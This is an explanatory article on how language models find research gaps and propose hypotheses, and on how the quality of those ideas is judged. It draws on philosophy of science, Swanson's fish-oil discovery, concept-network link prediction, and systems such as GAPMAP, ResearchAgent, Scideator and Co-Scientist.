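# Research ideas from language models: finding gaps, proposing hypotheses, and judging whether the ideas are good

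## What counts as a research idea

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read scientific papers, identify questions they leave open, and propose what to study next. Researchers call this stage, before anyone has tested the ideas, ideation. A field of study has developed around whether the models' ideas are good and how to judge them.

Attempts to automate scientific discovery predate language models. Around 1980, Herbert Simon and his colleagues built a program called BACON, which searched tables of measurements for regularities and recovered Kepler's third law of planetary motion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* recounts. But people had to give BACON its data and a well-defined space of possible answers. A language model starts from ordinary prose and can return a proposal on nearly any subject in seconds. Proposals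 are now easy to produce, and the hard part is judging them, which requires some vocabulary.

### From a topic to an idea

Suppose a psychologist is interested in sleep and memory in shift workers. This is a topic, an area of study without a specific question. The psychologist reads the published studies and finds that they all tested nurses within hours of a night shift, and that none tested whether nurses still remember what they learn at work after the next change of rota. This is a research gap, something the literature leaves unanswered, unresolved or untested.

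*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026), which introduced the RQ-Bench benchmark, lists unanswered questions, unresolved disagreements and untested assumptions as kinds of gap. The psychologist has found an unanswered question. If two studies had followed nurses through a change of rota and reached opposite results, the gap would be an unresolved disagreement. If everyone had assumed, without testing it, that daytime sleep stores memories as well as night-time sleep, the gap would be an untested assumption.

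A research question starts an investigation without specifying a method or an answer. For example, a psychologist might ask whether the order in which nurses' shifts rotate affects how much they remember of their training. A hypothesis is a proposed answer that evidence could support or contradict, such as that nurses whose shifts move forward, from morning to evening to night, remember more than nurses whose shifts move backward. The method is the procedure for answering the question. The psychologist could randomly assign wards to the two rotas, teach every nurse the same drug safety course, and test them a month later. A research idea is a question or hypothesis together with a proposed method, so the psychologist has one only after choosing how to study the question.

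The field uses the term more loosely. Kumar, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Unlock Novel Scientific Research Ideas?*, count any thought or suggestion aimed at solving a problem as an idea, while Sinhahajari and colleagues use the word only for a proposed method or approach. Two studies of "idea quality" may therefore have rated quite different things.

The steps do not always come in this order. *Before the Action* (2026) points out that discovery rarely starts from a well-posed question, and that the same facts usually support several legitimate directions. Another psychologist with the same papers might have asked about naps or lighting. So a machine-generated proposal is not wrong just because it differs from what scientists went on to do.

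### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software picks one and adds it to the passage, and the model computes again. After "the nurses on nights slept", the word "badly" might get a probability of 0.4 and "upstairs" 0.01. In training, developers adjust billions of internal numbers that determine these probabilities until the model predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. They then adjust the numbers further to favor answers that people rate highly or that pass automatic checks.

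This procedure does not look up papers. A model may reproduce a finding correctly, blend two findings or make one up, and its training text contains nothing published after a certain date. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search program finds relevant papers and adds their text to the model's input. An ideation system is a language model combined with prompts, search tools and ranking steps. Sinhahajari and colleagues describe some systems that also run several models together or add rounds of critique.

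Many of these systems, and many of the studies that assess them, need to measure how alike two texts are. They do it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The common measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses two. Let "naps help nurses remember" be (3, 4), "short sleeps aid recall in hospital staff" be (4, 3), and "zinc slows rust on bridges" be (4, −3). Each list has length 5. The first two score (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, nearly the maximum of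 1. The first and third score (12 − 12) / 25 = 0, so they are treated as unrelated.

Embedding similarity is a useful but crude measure of whether two ideas match. "Naps help nurses remember" and "naps stop nurses remembering" share a subject and most of their words, so their embeddings may be close together even though the claims contradict each other. In a small test by Kumar and colleagues of whether pairs of ideas matched, a similarity measure built on embeddings was correct 75.4% of the time, and a prompted GPT model was correct 91.8% of the time.

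### Finding a hypothesis and defending it

Suppose the nurses on one ward remember their training better than nurses elsewhere, though they sleep less. That is surprising. It would not be surprising if the ward let its staff nap at three in the morning and naps helped to fix memories. So the nap hypothesis deserves a look. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the name abduction to reasoning of this kind, which runs from a surprising fact C to a hypothesis A that would make C "a matter of course". Peirce thought it the only logical operation that introduces a new idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Deduction then works out what else should be true if the hypothesis holds, and induction weighs the results of checking. (Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" for inference to the best explanation, which belongs to the assessment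 of theories.)

Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that Peirce's pattern produces no new ideas. One of its premises is that naps would explain the result, so somebody must have thought of naps before making the inference. The pattern makes more sense as a filter that picks out which of the hypotheses already proposed merit investigation. Even then the filter is loose, because a better teacher or younger nurses on the ward would also make the result unsurprising.

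Philosophers dispute whether language models perform abduction. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) argues that they only appear to, because they have learned the statistical patterns of human writing, which is full of people explaining surprising facts. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) adds that a successful hypothesis does not show that a system reasoned its way to it, and that models become unreliable at such tasks as problems grow more complex and novel.

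How much this matters for a particular idea depends on a distinction Reichenbach (1938) drew in *Experience and Prediction*. He separated the way a thinker finds a theorem, which he called the context of discovery, from the way the thinker presents it to the public, which he called the context of justification. Karl Popper drew the line more sharply. He held that how an idea occurs to someone is a matter for psychology, and that the logic of science concerns only the tests the idea must face. On this view, the nap hypothesis should be judged only by the memory scores, whether the psychologist or a chatbot came up with it. Its origin can still matter in practice, because someone with five hundred proposals and money to test three has good reason to ask how earlier proposals from the same source turned out.

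### Worth pursuing and probably true

Choosing those three is a different task from deciding which of the five hundred to believe. Fischer (2025), in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, explains this distinction, which the philosopher Larry Laudan drew in 1977. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, while pursuing it means working on it. Scientists often pursue theories that are less worthy of belief than their rivals. Laudan thought this was justified by how quickly a line of research solves problems, regardless of how many it has solved so far. For example, many nineteenth-century chemists spent years developing John Dalton's atomic theory while declining to accept it, according to Whitt (1990) in *Theory Pursuit*.

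The usual modern example is the stomach ulcer, which Fleisher (2022) discusses in *Pursuit and Inquisitive Reasons*. In 1980 physicians agreed that excess acid, often due to stress, caused ulcers. Treatments based on that theory worked reasonably well, and an influential 1954 study suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren still pursued the theory that bacteria cause many ulcers, and eventually won a Nobel Prize for it. Fleisher argues that they were rational to start pursuing it, although the evidence then favored acid.

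Fleisher's argument does not depend on improbable theories turning out to be true. This matters because examples of success may reflect hindsight, since people rarely write papers about improbable theories that stayed improbable. Most testable theories are false, but testing one still produces evidence, and inquiry moves forward even when the theory fails. Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, point out that physicists reasoned this way about the Higgs boson, expecting to learn a great deal from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the particle or ruled it out.

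Curtis-Trudel, Roe and Voudouris (2025), in *How deep learning can justify pursuit, and why it matters*, turn the thought into a sum. Work on a hypothesis can end in acceptance, in rejection or without a verdict. Each outcome has a value V and a probability Pr, given that someone does the work:

worth of pursuit = V(accept) × Pr(accept) + V(reject) × Pr(reject) + V(no verdict) × Pr(no verdict) − expected cost

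The rotating-shift hypothesis might have a 10% chance of acceptance, worth 100 units, a 60% chance of rejection, worth 20, and a 30% chance of no verdict, worth nothing. Its expected value is then 10 + 12 + 0 = 22, or 12 after subtracting 10 for the resources the study uses. The hypothesis that nurses who sleep three hours remember less than nurses who sleep eight might have a 90% chance of acceptance, worth only 5 because everyone already believes it, a 5% chance of rejection, worth 50 because it would astonish people, and a 5% chance of no verdict. Its expected value is 4.5 + 2.5 = 7, or -3 after the same subtraction. The hypothesis that is almost certainly true is therefore less worth testing, and more than half the expected value of the rotating-shift hypothesis comes from the chance of rejecting it.

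These figures are made up, and real ones are hard to find. Fischer concedes that scientists have very few general guidelines for comparing one gain in knowledge with another. Curtis-Trudel and colleagues also warn of "illusions of pursuitworthiness". Deep learning, the technique behind language models, is so quick and easy to use that scientists may overrate the ideas it suggests. Peirce complained more than a century ago that hypotheses come in great numbers, while checking each one takes time, energy and money. Language models add to the number of hypotheses, which still have to be tested, as with the nurses' memory test.

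### Five separate qualities

"Good" therefore covers several things that can come apart.

| Quality | What it concerns | An idea high on this and low on another |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | How far the idea differs in substance from what some person, model or body of literature already contained | Assign nurses by lottery to forty years of day or night work: new, but not feasible |
| Feasibility | Whether available time, money, data and methods suffice | Give nurses a word list before and after one night shift: easy, but not new |
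| Soundness | Whether the reasoning holds together and the study could answer its question | Run a careful trial of naps that finds no benefit: sound, but naps are not effective |
| Effectiveness | Whether the method works, or the hypothesis holds, when someone tests it | Brighten the desk lamps so that nurses read the test faster: effective, but of little significance |
| Significance | How much success would matter to the field | Test a pill that replaces sleep, with no comparison group: important if it worked, but not sound |

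A reader can estimate all five from a written proposal, but the estimate of effectiveness is a forecast that researchers can test only by carrying out the study.

Surveys do not always ask about each quality of an idea separately. Kumar and colleagues asked their expert raters separate questions about relevance and novelty, but combined factual correctness and feasibility in a single question, which raters answered with "possible" or "not possible". A rater who chose "not possible" might have meant that the idea rested on a mistake or that it was too expensive to carry out.

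### Three hard cases

The question "Why do some people thrive on night work?" is vague, but it may be the most valuable sentence in a research proposal. It is not yet an idea, because it doesn't include a way to pursue it. Without a proposed study, nobody can rate its feasibility or effectiveness. It can instead be judged by how many good hypotheses it would yield (about age, genes, daylight, or who takes such jobs in the first place). A rating form designed for finished proposals will fairly mark it down as an unworkable proposal, but that score doesn't measure its value as a question.

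The claim that three hours of sleep are worse for memory than eight is precise and testable, but it is almost certainly true, so there is little to gain from testing it. Laudan argues in *The Epistemic, the Cognitive, and the Social* that scientists want more than truth from a theory, and that a theory can be bad without being false. Any broad theory implies countless narrower statements, each at least as probable as the theory itself. For example, if forward-rotating shifts help all nurses remember, then they help left-handed nurses in Leeds remember. The claim about left-handed nurses is at least as likely to be true as the claim about all nurses, but no one would prefer it.

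Two concepts picked at random, such as shift work and violin varnish, don't make a research idea. The pair contains no question, hypothesis or method, and nothing suggests why either concept should bear on the other. It may well be new, so it would fit the old saying that Kumar and colleagues start from, that an idea is a new combination of old elements. A program that measured novelty by distance between embeddings could also score it highly. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. Those two subjects looked about as remote from each other, but published findings about blood connected them.

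## Finding what is missing from the literature

Anyone looking for research gaps has to distinguish overlooked connections from pairs of topics with no apparent reason to be connected. Both look the same in a database of papers. Before Swanson wrote about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome, no one had proposed that fish oil might relieve the condition, just as no one had proposed a connection between shift work and violin varnish.

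### Why a study might not exist

Suppose the psychologist searches for studies of whether a nap before a night shift helps nurses learn a new procedure, and finds none. Nobody may have thought of it. Sleep researchers and people who train nurses read different journals, so both groups could miss an idea that requires knowledge of both fields. That would make the gap an opportunity, but there are at least four other explanations.

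A gap in the literature may exist because someone ran the study, found no benefit and never published it. *Modeling gene-by-environment interaction in comorbid depression with alcohol use disorders*, which counts how often terms occur together in medical papers, mentions the bias against publishing negative results. This bias can make the remaining gaps worse than a random sample of ideas. Suppose researchers have tried 100 ideas about napping, and journals published all 20 that worked but only 20 of the 80 that failed. A reader of the literature would see the other 60 ideas as gaps, although all of them failed.

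The study may also be impossible to run. A hospital could refuse to let a researcher randomly choose which nurses give out drugs without rest. Or the study may already exist under another name. A sleep laboratory might have called it "prophylactic napping and procedural skill acquisition in rotating staff", which a search for "nurse" and "learn" would miss. Adamidi, Chatzopoulos and Vergoulis (2026), in *Scientific Knowledge Discovery in the Age of Large Language Models*, point out that searchers must anticipate changes in terminology and risk duplicating work they overlook.

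Finally, the gap may not matter. Presumably no one has tested whether nurses learn more after napping under a green blanket than under a blue one, and a program could list thousands of gaps like this. In the earlier sum for the value of pursuing a hypothesis, accepting or rejecting this one would be worth about nothing, which leaves only the cost of testing it. A quick check is to ask what anyone would do differently after each possible answer. Neither answer here would change what hospitals buy or what scientists believe about sleep.

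Peng, Bonifield and Smalheiser (2017), in *Gaps within the Biomedical Literature*, counted absences in medicine. They took articles on ten diseases and ten biological processes from PubMed, a database whose indexers tag each article with standard subject headings. If two headings had nothing to do with each other, chance alone would still put them on the same article a predictable number of times:

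expected joint articles = (articles with heading 1 × articles with heading 2) / all articles on the subject

In a subject with 10,000 articles, two headings that appear on 400 and 500 of them should appear together on about 20 by chance. The researchers called a pair of headings a gap if chance predicted at least ten shared articles but there were none by the end of 2005. They found 5,221 gaps. Articles published over the next five years filled 30.7% of them, and these articles averaged 65 citations, compared with 52 for others on the same subjects.

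So an absence does carry some information when both topics are common in an active field. But the gaps were a mixed lot. Few articles carry both "Fatal Outcome" and "Mortality", because indexers use one heading for the death of an individual and the other for deaths in a population. "Assisted suicide" and the enzyme thymidine kinase never met because there is little to say about them together. Of 862 pairs with similarly weak ties, only 9.3% filled up. Of 185 pairs that occurred together more often than chance elsewhere in medicine, and in the output of individual researchers, 47.6% did. (That comparison flatters the predictor somewhat. Peng and colleagues measured the ties in a 2015 copy of the database, which already contained the articles that filled the gaps.)

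Scientists were therefore most likely to fill the gaps they were already close to, where a program's help is least useful. In research on cell death, liver cancer and neurons stayed unconnected throughout, although liver cancer cells and neurons share many biochemical pathways.

### Fish oil, blood and cold fingers

Swanson looked for gaps between groups of researchers who don't read one another's work. He used the term "undiscovered public knowledge" for knowledge whose pieces are all in print but which nobody has put together. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* (Bekhuis, 2006) lists his other cases, including a link between magnesium and migraine.

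In Raynaud's syndrome, blood vessels in the fingers go into spasm in the cold and cut off the blood supply. Swanson's argument joins three concepts, A, B and C, and *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, recounts it in roughly these steps:

1. Start with C, Raynaud's syndrome. A few papers reported that patients' blood was unusually viscous and that their red cells were less able to bend.
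2. Treat these properties of the blood as B, and search for papers about them whose titles don't mention Raynaud's.
3. Some of those papers reported that A, dietary fish oil, makes blood less viscous and red cells more flexible.
4. Infer that fish oil might relieve Raynaud's syndrome, since it pushes B in the opposite direction from the disease.

The papers on fish oil and the papers on Raynaud's did not cite each other, so a reader following references from one group would not have reached the other. The direction of each effect is essential, because if fish oil had thickened the blood, the same three concepts would have suggested that patients avoid it.

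*EpiphaNet* distinguishes open discovery, which starts from one concept and arrives at a new one, from closed discovery, which starts from two concepts and looks for what connects them. The steps above describe an open search, but *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* states that Swanson did not use the open method in this case. This matters for automating the method because a closed search needs someone to have suspected fish oil already, which is the same complaint Frankfurt made about Peirce.

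A clinical test soon followed. DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah (1989), in *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, randomly assigned 32 patients to twelve daily capsules of fish oil or olive oil, then chilled their hands and timed how long an attack took to start. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Among patients whose Raynaud's was not secondary to another disease, the researchers could no longer provoke an attack in five of the eleven who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with secondary Raynaud's did not benefit.

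Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, took an early report of the trial as support for his method. The trial is decent support for one prediction, but it was small, and several of its results only just reached statistical significance. The reported outcomes were attacks, blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers, which are evidence about whether A helps C but leave open whether B is the reason. A single success also doesn't show how many other A–B–C chains would have failed.

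There are many such chains. Suppose papers connect Raynaud's to 50 intermediate terms, and each of those to 200 other things. That makes 10,000 paths. If every endpoint lies on four of them, there are still 2,500 candidate treatments and causes for a single disease, some of them irrelevant. *Extending the mutual information measure* ranked candidates by how many intermediate terms they shared with the disease. Fish oil came 1,025th for Raynaud's, and magnesium came 166th for migraine. A statistical measure of association placed them lower, at 1,512th and 458th.

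### Predicting which concepts will meet

Before language models could read papers well enough, researchers tried to use past publications to narrow down the candidate gaps. In *Predicting Research Trends with Semantic and Neural Networks*, Krenn and Zeilinger (2019) built a network of 6,368 concepts from 750,000 physics papers, most of them from journals going back to 1919. They linked two concepts whenever a title or abstract mentioned both. Finding a gap then means predicting which unlinked concepts a future paper will link, a task called link prediction.

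For each pair of unlinked concepts, they computed 17 numbers, such as how many links each concept had and how many neighbors the two shared. They trained a neural network on data from earlier years and tested it on held-out later years. It scored an AUC of 0.85 on links formed by 2017. AUC is the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen pair that physicists later linked above a randomly chosen pair that they did not, so guessing scores 0.5.

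The Science4Cast contest of 2021 repeated the exercise on AI research. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) describes a network of 64,719 concepts drawn from 143,000 papers. Papers had linked about 17.9 million pairs of concepts, less than 1% of the roughly 2.09 billion possible pairs.

The best of ten methods reached an AUC of 0.93 for new links, and the figure passed 0.99 for links that at least three papers would make. Yet one of the simplest methods also did well, beating several that used machine learning. It just adds up how many links the two concepts already have:

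score(i, j) = kᵢ + kⱼ

Adding the two concepts' links gives a score of 1,500 for a pair with 900 and 600 links, but only 90 for an obscure pair with 50 and 40. Popular topics keep gaining links to new topics because many people work on them, so much of what looks like foresight here reflects how popular the topics already are.

A program with a high AUC can still make many wrong suggestions, because so few pairs are ever linked. Krenn and colleagues asked for a ranking of 10 million unlinked pairs, of which between 1% and 3% later became linked. If the share were 2%, 200,000 pairs would become linked. A program with an AUC near 0.93 might flag 80% of those, along with 10% of the rest. That would be 160,000 correct suggestions and 980,000 wrong ones, so about one suggestion in seven would be right.

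Even a correct prediction identifies only a pair of concepts. An edge in the network would look the same whether fish oil thinned the blood or thickened it, so the network loses the reasoning that made Swanson's pair a hypothesis. The network also contains only concepts that already have names. By Krenn and Zeilinger's count, the term "qubit" first appeared in physics papers in 1995, so no network built from the papers of 1994 could have suggested studying qubits. A forecast that two topics will be studied together also doesn't show whether the resulting research will be important.

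Krenn and Zeilinger also pointed out that surprising ideas are by definition hard to predict, so they looked for pairs of concepts with unusual positions in the network as well. They suggested photosynthesis and laser printing, for example, as a pair of less-studied concepts with few shared neighbors, but like shift work and violin varnish, this pair is not yet a research idea.

### Gaps that authors point out

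A language model can work with whole sentences, including those in which authors admit what they don't know. *GAPMAP* (Salem, White and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models find two kinds of gap in research papers. Authors state explicit gaps directly, with a phrase such as "remains unknown", while readers have to infer implicit ones. In the paper's example of an implicit gap, a compound improves a biological marker in mice, but the marker tracks human illness poorly. A reader can infer that nobody knows whether the compound helps patients.

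To find implicit gaps, the researchers used TABI (Toulmin-Abductive Bucketed Inference), a scheme named after the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument. The model states the inferred gap as a claim, quotes the passages that support it (the grounds), and writes a sentence explaining why the grounds lead to the claim (the warrant). It then sorts the claim into a "more probable" or a "less probable" bucket. In the mouse example, the warrant would be that a marker can't show that patients get better if it doesn't track illness.

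They used three text collections for the main tests. One held 657 gap statements from 286 paragraphs of biodiversity assessments, and another held statements of challenges and research directions from COVID-19 papers. For implicit gaps, the team annotated 212 biomedical paragraphs by hand. The biodiversity results are F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of a model's answers that were right) and recall (the share of the right answers that it found):

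F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Model | Explicit, biodiversity (F1) | Explicit, COVID-19 (% of 973 found) | Implicit (paragraphs correct, of 212) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.79 | 63.5 | 179 |
| GPT-4o | 0.74 | 27.9 | 171 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 30.9 | 171 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.81 | 41.7 | 163 |
| Llama-4-17B | 0.76 | 37.2 | 135 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 14.4 | 65 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.74 | 17.2 | 48 |

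The explicit scores come from tests that gave the models text in pieces of up to 1,000 words. Newer models have since overtaken all of these, so current ones would probably score at least this high. Scores dropped from biodiversity to COVID-19 partly because COVID-19 papers often conveyed a gap through an odd number or an unexpected result, without a phrase that signaled it.

The scores for implicit gaps are less impressive than they look. A paragraph counted as correct if any one of the model's claims matched the expected gap, and extra claims were not penalized. If each guess had an independent 30% chance of matching, at least one of five guesses would match 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the time, close to GPT-5's 84%. A claim counted as a match if a smaller language model estimated a probability above 0.4 that the claim and the expected answer implied each other. The models also needed three worked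 examples in their instructions. Without them, even GPT-5 produced vague restatements and unsupported guesses.

### Gaps that nobody has written down

For the implicit test, Salem and colleagues took paragraphs from papers that ended with a proposed future direction, hid the ending, and asked the models to infer it. The author of each paragraph had already done the hard work of noticing the gap, choosing the facts that reveal it, and putting them together. Completing such a paragraph shows that a model can draw the conclusion from the right facts. Someone looking for a gap that no one has noticed has to find those facts first, often in papers that don't cite each other.

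A smaller trial in the same study came closer to this. GPT-4o read about two dozen full papers and listed gaps and future directions, and 18 of the papers' authors judged the results. They agreed that 83.3% of the gaps were factually correct. When asked whether the questions were still open, they agreed fully in 56% of cases and partly in another 25.9%. They accepted 65% of the proposed directions and rejected the rest mainly as infeasible, citing limits of technology or money, or saying that the work belonged to other groups. In these authors' judgment, then, the model was better at identifying gaps than at judging whether they could be filled.

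In *SGHA*, Gharat and Komiyama (2026) built a system that looks for gaps spread across many papers. A small language model turns each paper into short statements with a fixed set of relations, such as "method X assumes Y" or "method X fails under Z". A conventional program joins these statements into a network that, unlike Krenn's, records how the concepts are related. The program then searches the network for patterns that suggest a gap. In one pattern, a method relies on an assumption, and another paper reports trouble when that assumption fails. Other patterns are several methods that fail under the same condition, or a limitation that many papers mention but none addresses.

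The language model then argues over each candidate gap in several roles, including a supporter and a skeptic. The supporter looks for evidence that the gap is real, and the skeptic looks for papers that already fill it. In one case, the system identified that the analysis of a decision-making algorithm assumed a linear rule for rewards, while related work pointed to nonlinear cases. The skeptic found that the source papers already mentioned approximations for such cases, so the gap was narrower than it had looked. The system started with 1,250 machine-learning papers and developed the 39 gaps that survived into 15 families of research problems.

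Five language models gave the 15 problems an average score of 5.99 out of 10 for how well they were formulated. Ideas from a rival system scored 4.55 when it ran on the same small model and 5.84 when it ran on the much stronger Claude Opus. But the judges were not asked whether the problems were new or correct. The system looked for earlier solutions only in the papers it had chosen, 250 per subject, and in one subject it obtained usable text from only 137 of them. A paper that already solves one of the problems could easily be among the other 113 or outside the collection.

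Gharat and Komiyama let their system report that a body of papers supports no good problem. The benchmark by Sinhahajari and colleagues instead instructs models to report at least one gap and exactly five research questions. A model that must always find a gap will report trivial ones when it has nothing better.

Wider reading would help the skeptic, and models now make it fast and cheap. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models*, had models sort papers by relevance and then tabulate their methods and materials, so little-studied directions show up as low counts. They estimate that a model can screen 10,000 titles and abstracts in about four minutes for $41, while a person would need 83 hours. The best model's accuracy on relevant papers and its accuracy on irrelevant papers averaged 96% to 98%. But even a screen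 that keeps 96% of 1,000 relevant papers drops 40, and a topic studied only in those 40 will look unstudied.

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI tools with a published human review of 102 articles on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings warm air and thunderstorms to northwestern Europe. The tools were useful for finding and reading papers but poor at synthesizing them. When asked to suggest future research, all three proposed topics broader than the Spanish plume, and two came close to the topics in the human review. That is a fair result for tools meant to do what reviewers do, but this kind of comparison can't distinguish a real gap that the reviewers missed from a bad suggestion.

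## How language models generate hypotheses from published work

Once an ideation system has a gap to work on, it has to propose an answer and a way to test it. Most systems give a language model some papers and ask it for a proposal. They differ in how often they call the model, what information they give it between calls, and how many proposals they keep.

### From one prompt to several

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compares five systems that all start from the titles and abstracts of the same five papers. The simplest sends the model a single prompt, which contains the papers, a request for a new research idea and a format for the answer. The model writes the idea in one pass, and the program returns it. If three of the papers concern nurses' sleep and two concern staff training, the output will probably be a plausible proposal about both, but no step checks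 whether it is new or workable. (A Stanford ideation agent, whose output experts later rated against human ideas, ran prompts of this kind thousands of times and then sorted the results.)

In 2024, Sakana AI and its university partners released the AI Scientist, which added repeated self-criticism. The model drafts an idea, is prompted to find faults in it, and writes a revised version. Between drafts it can search for related papers. Later stages write code for the idea, run experiments and draft a paper. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Nature* that one of the resulting manuscripts scored above a workshop's average acceptance threshold.

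Self-criticism can fix a vague method or add a missing comparison group, but it produces no new evidence. Researchers usually revise an idea because of something they have learned. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) traced how eight real projects changed. In one, the researchers wanted a program that could describe tables in words after training on a few hundred examples. Their first design switched between copying words from the table and composing its own. The program learned to copy from those examples but not to compose, so they replaced only the composing half with a model that had already learned to write from other text.

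A model that rewrites an untested proposal has no test results to work from, but the rewrite can still look better. Li and Chen gave a judge 26 pairs of final texts, and in ten pairs the judge rated an untested rewrite above the version that the researchers had carried out.

Baek, Jauhar and colleagues (2024), in *ResearchAgent*, split the work into stages. Their system starts from a core paper, chosen because other papers cite it often, and adds papers that cite it or that it cites. It then calls the model three times:

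problem = f(papers)

method = f(problem, papers)

experiment = f(problem, method, papers)

The system produces a problem, a method and an experimental plan. Other copies of the model review each part, scoring it against criteria derived from human researchers' judgments and returning comments. The system then revises the part. Splitting the work this way makes the model address all three parts, but a trivial problem will get a careful method and experiment unless a reviewer points out that it is trivial.

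ResearchAgent also suggests concepts that the papers don't mention. It counts how often concepts occur together across many papers, and scores each outside concept e by how well it fits the concepts e₁, e₂ and so on in the papers at hand:

score(e) = P(e) × P(e₁ | e) × P(e₂ | e) × …

Suppose the papers are about night shifts and memory. If 1% of all papers mention caffeine, and of those 4% mention night shifts and 10% mention memory, then caffeine scores 0.01 × 0.04 × 0.10 = 0.00004. An unrelated concept such as varnish would score far lower. The formula keeps out random pairings by favoring concepts that already appear alongside those in the papers, but scientists are likely to make these connections without help.

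### Recombining parts of papers

*Scideator* (Radensky, Siangliulue and colleagues, 2024) breaks papers into parts and recombines the parts. For each paper, a model writes three short phrases: the purpose (the problem), the mechanism (the proposed solution) and the evaluation (how the researchers check that the solution works). A new idea joins one paper's purpose to another paper's mechanism.

The user supplies some papers and, optionally, a topic. The model invents pairs of a purpose and a mechanism at three distances from those papers, then searches for a real paper to match each pair. Near pairs stay within the topic, far pairs come from a related area of computer science, and very far pairs come from another area altogether and share only a broad analogy. The model then lists six analogies between two groups of papers, keeps the two strongest, and turns each into an idea. In one example,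 the user's paper was about helping people develop research questions, and a near paper used discussion agents with structured questions to help people form hypotheses about crime stories. Both use dialogue to guide someone toward an idea, so the second paper's mechanism might serve the first paper's purpose.

The analogy gives a reason for combining the two parts, which an arbitrary pairing such as shift work and violin varnish lacks. Scideator then compares the idea with the ten papers whose parts overlap with it most. If it classifies the idea as not novel, it suggests replacing one part. But it defines an idea as novel if it differs from those papers in at least one part, so a single replacement may be enough to change the classification.

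Twenty-two computer science researchers tried Scideator and a plainer tool built on the same model. They reported that Scideator supported their creativity better, especially in exploring different ideas. These reports reflect their experience of using the tool and don't measure the quality of the resulting ideas.

### Hypotheses from data

Unlike these designs, which all work from text, HypoGeniC, which Yangqiaoyu Zhou, Haokun Liu and colleagues published in 2024, starts from labeled data, such as hotel reviews marked as genuine or fake. The model looks at a few examples and proposes hypotheses, for instance that fake reviews contain fewer concrete details. It then uses each hypothesis to label more examples, and a program records how often each hypothesis gives the right label. The program collects examples that the leading hypotheses get wrong, and the model proposes new hypotheses to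 account for them. Hypotheses with few trials get a bonus, so that a promising new one is tested fairly before the program can drop it. The output is a list of hypotheses ranked by how well they predict the labels. The same group later combined this method with hypotheses drawn from papers.

Hypotheses from HypoGeniC therefore come with some evidence, but only that they predict well in one dataset. Given hospital records, such a system might find that nurses on backward-rotating shifts remember less of their training, but the wards that use those shifts may also be short of staff, which could explain the difference.

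### Designs since 2025

Li and Chen report that by late 2025 several systems were using the results of their own experiments to generate the next round of ideas. According to a Nature Asia press release (2026), Robin, a system from the research organization FutureHouse, proposes biology experiments, interprets the results and refines its hypotheses. Other systems arrange papers in the order in which a field developed, or keep many candidate ideas and expand the most promising.

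In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used models to analyze 1,947 machine-learning papers, including rejected submissions, and condensed them into 15 patterns for getting from a problem to a method. Their system, IdeaSpark, identifies what is holding up progress on a problem, selects patterns that fit, writes one candidate idea, and searches for earlier work that would make the idea redundant.

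The rejected papers used the same patterns as the accepted ones, so following a successful pattern is not enough to make an idea good. IdeaSpark uses the rejections mainly as a record of how each pattern can fail. Automated judges rated its proposals above those of models working without the patterns, but the study had no human raters.

### The agents in Co-Scientist

Some systems now choose among competing ideas. In *Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (2026), several agents each propose an idea, and the system compares the ideas to select one. Google's Co-Scientist does this on a much larger scale. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues described its design in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (*Nature*, May 2026). Its agents all run on Gemini 2.0 models, with different prompts and tools for different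 jobs.

A scientist writes a research goal in ordinary language, either as a single statement or as a long document with hundreds of papers attached. A Supervisor agent turns the goal into a plan. By default, hypotheses must fit the goal and be plausible, new, testable and safe. The Supervisor then assigns tasks to six specialized agents, which can work in parallel, and uses their progress to decide what to run next.

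The Generation agent writes the first hypotheses. It searches the web, summarizes what it reads and builds on the summary. It also simulates debates between experts and looks for assumptions that would lead to a discovery if true. In later rounds, it reviews the existing hypotheses to find areas they don't cover.

The Reflection agent first reviews the hypotheses quickly, without searching, to discard obvious failures, then looks up relevant papers for a full review. For a deeper check, it breaks a hypothesis into assumptions, breaks those into smaller ones, and evaluates each separately. If an assumption is wrong, the agent checks whether the hypothesis depends on it. The agent may also work through a proposed mechanism step by step to see where it would fail, or check whether the hypothesis explains puzzling published results.

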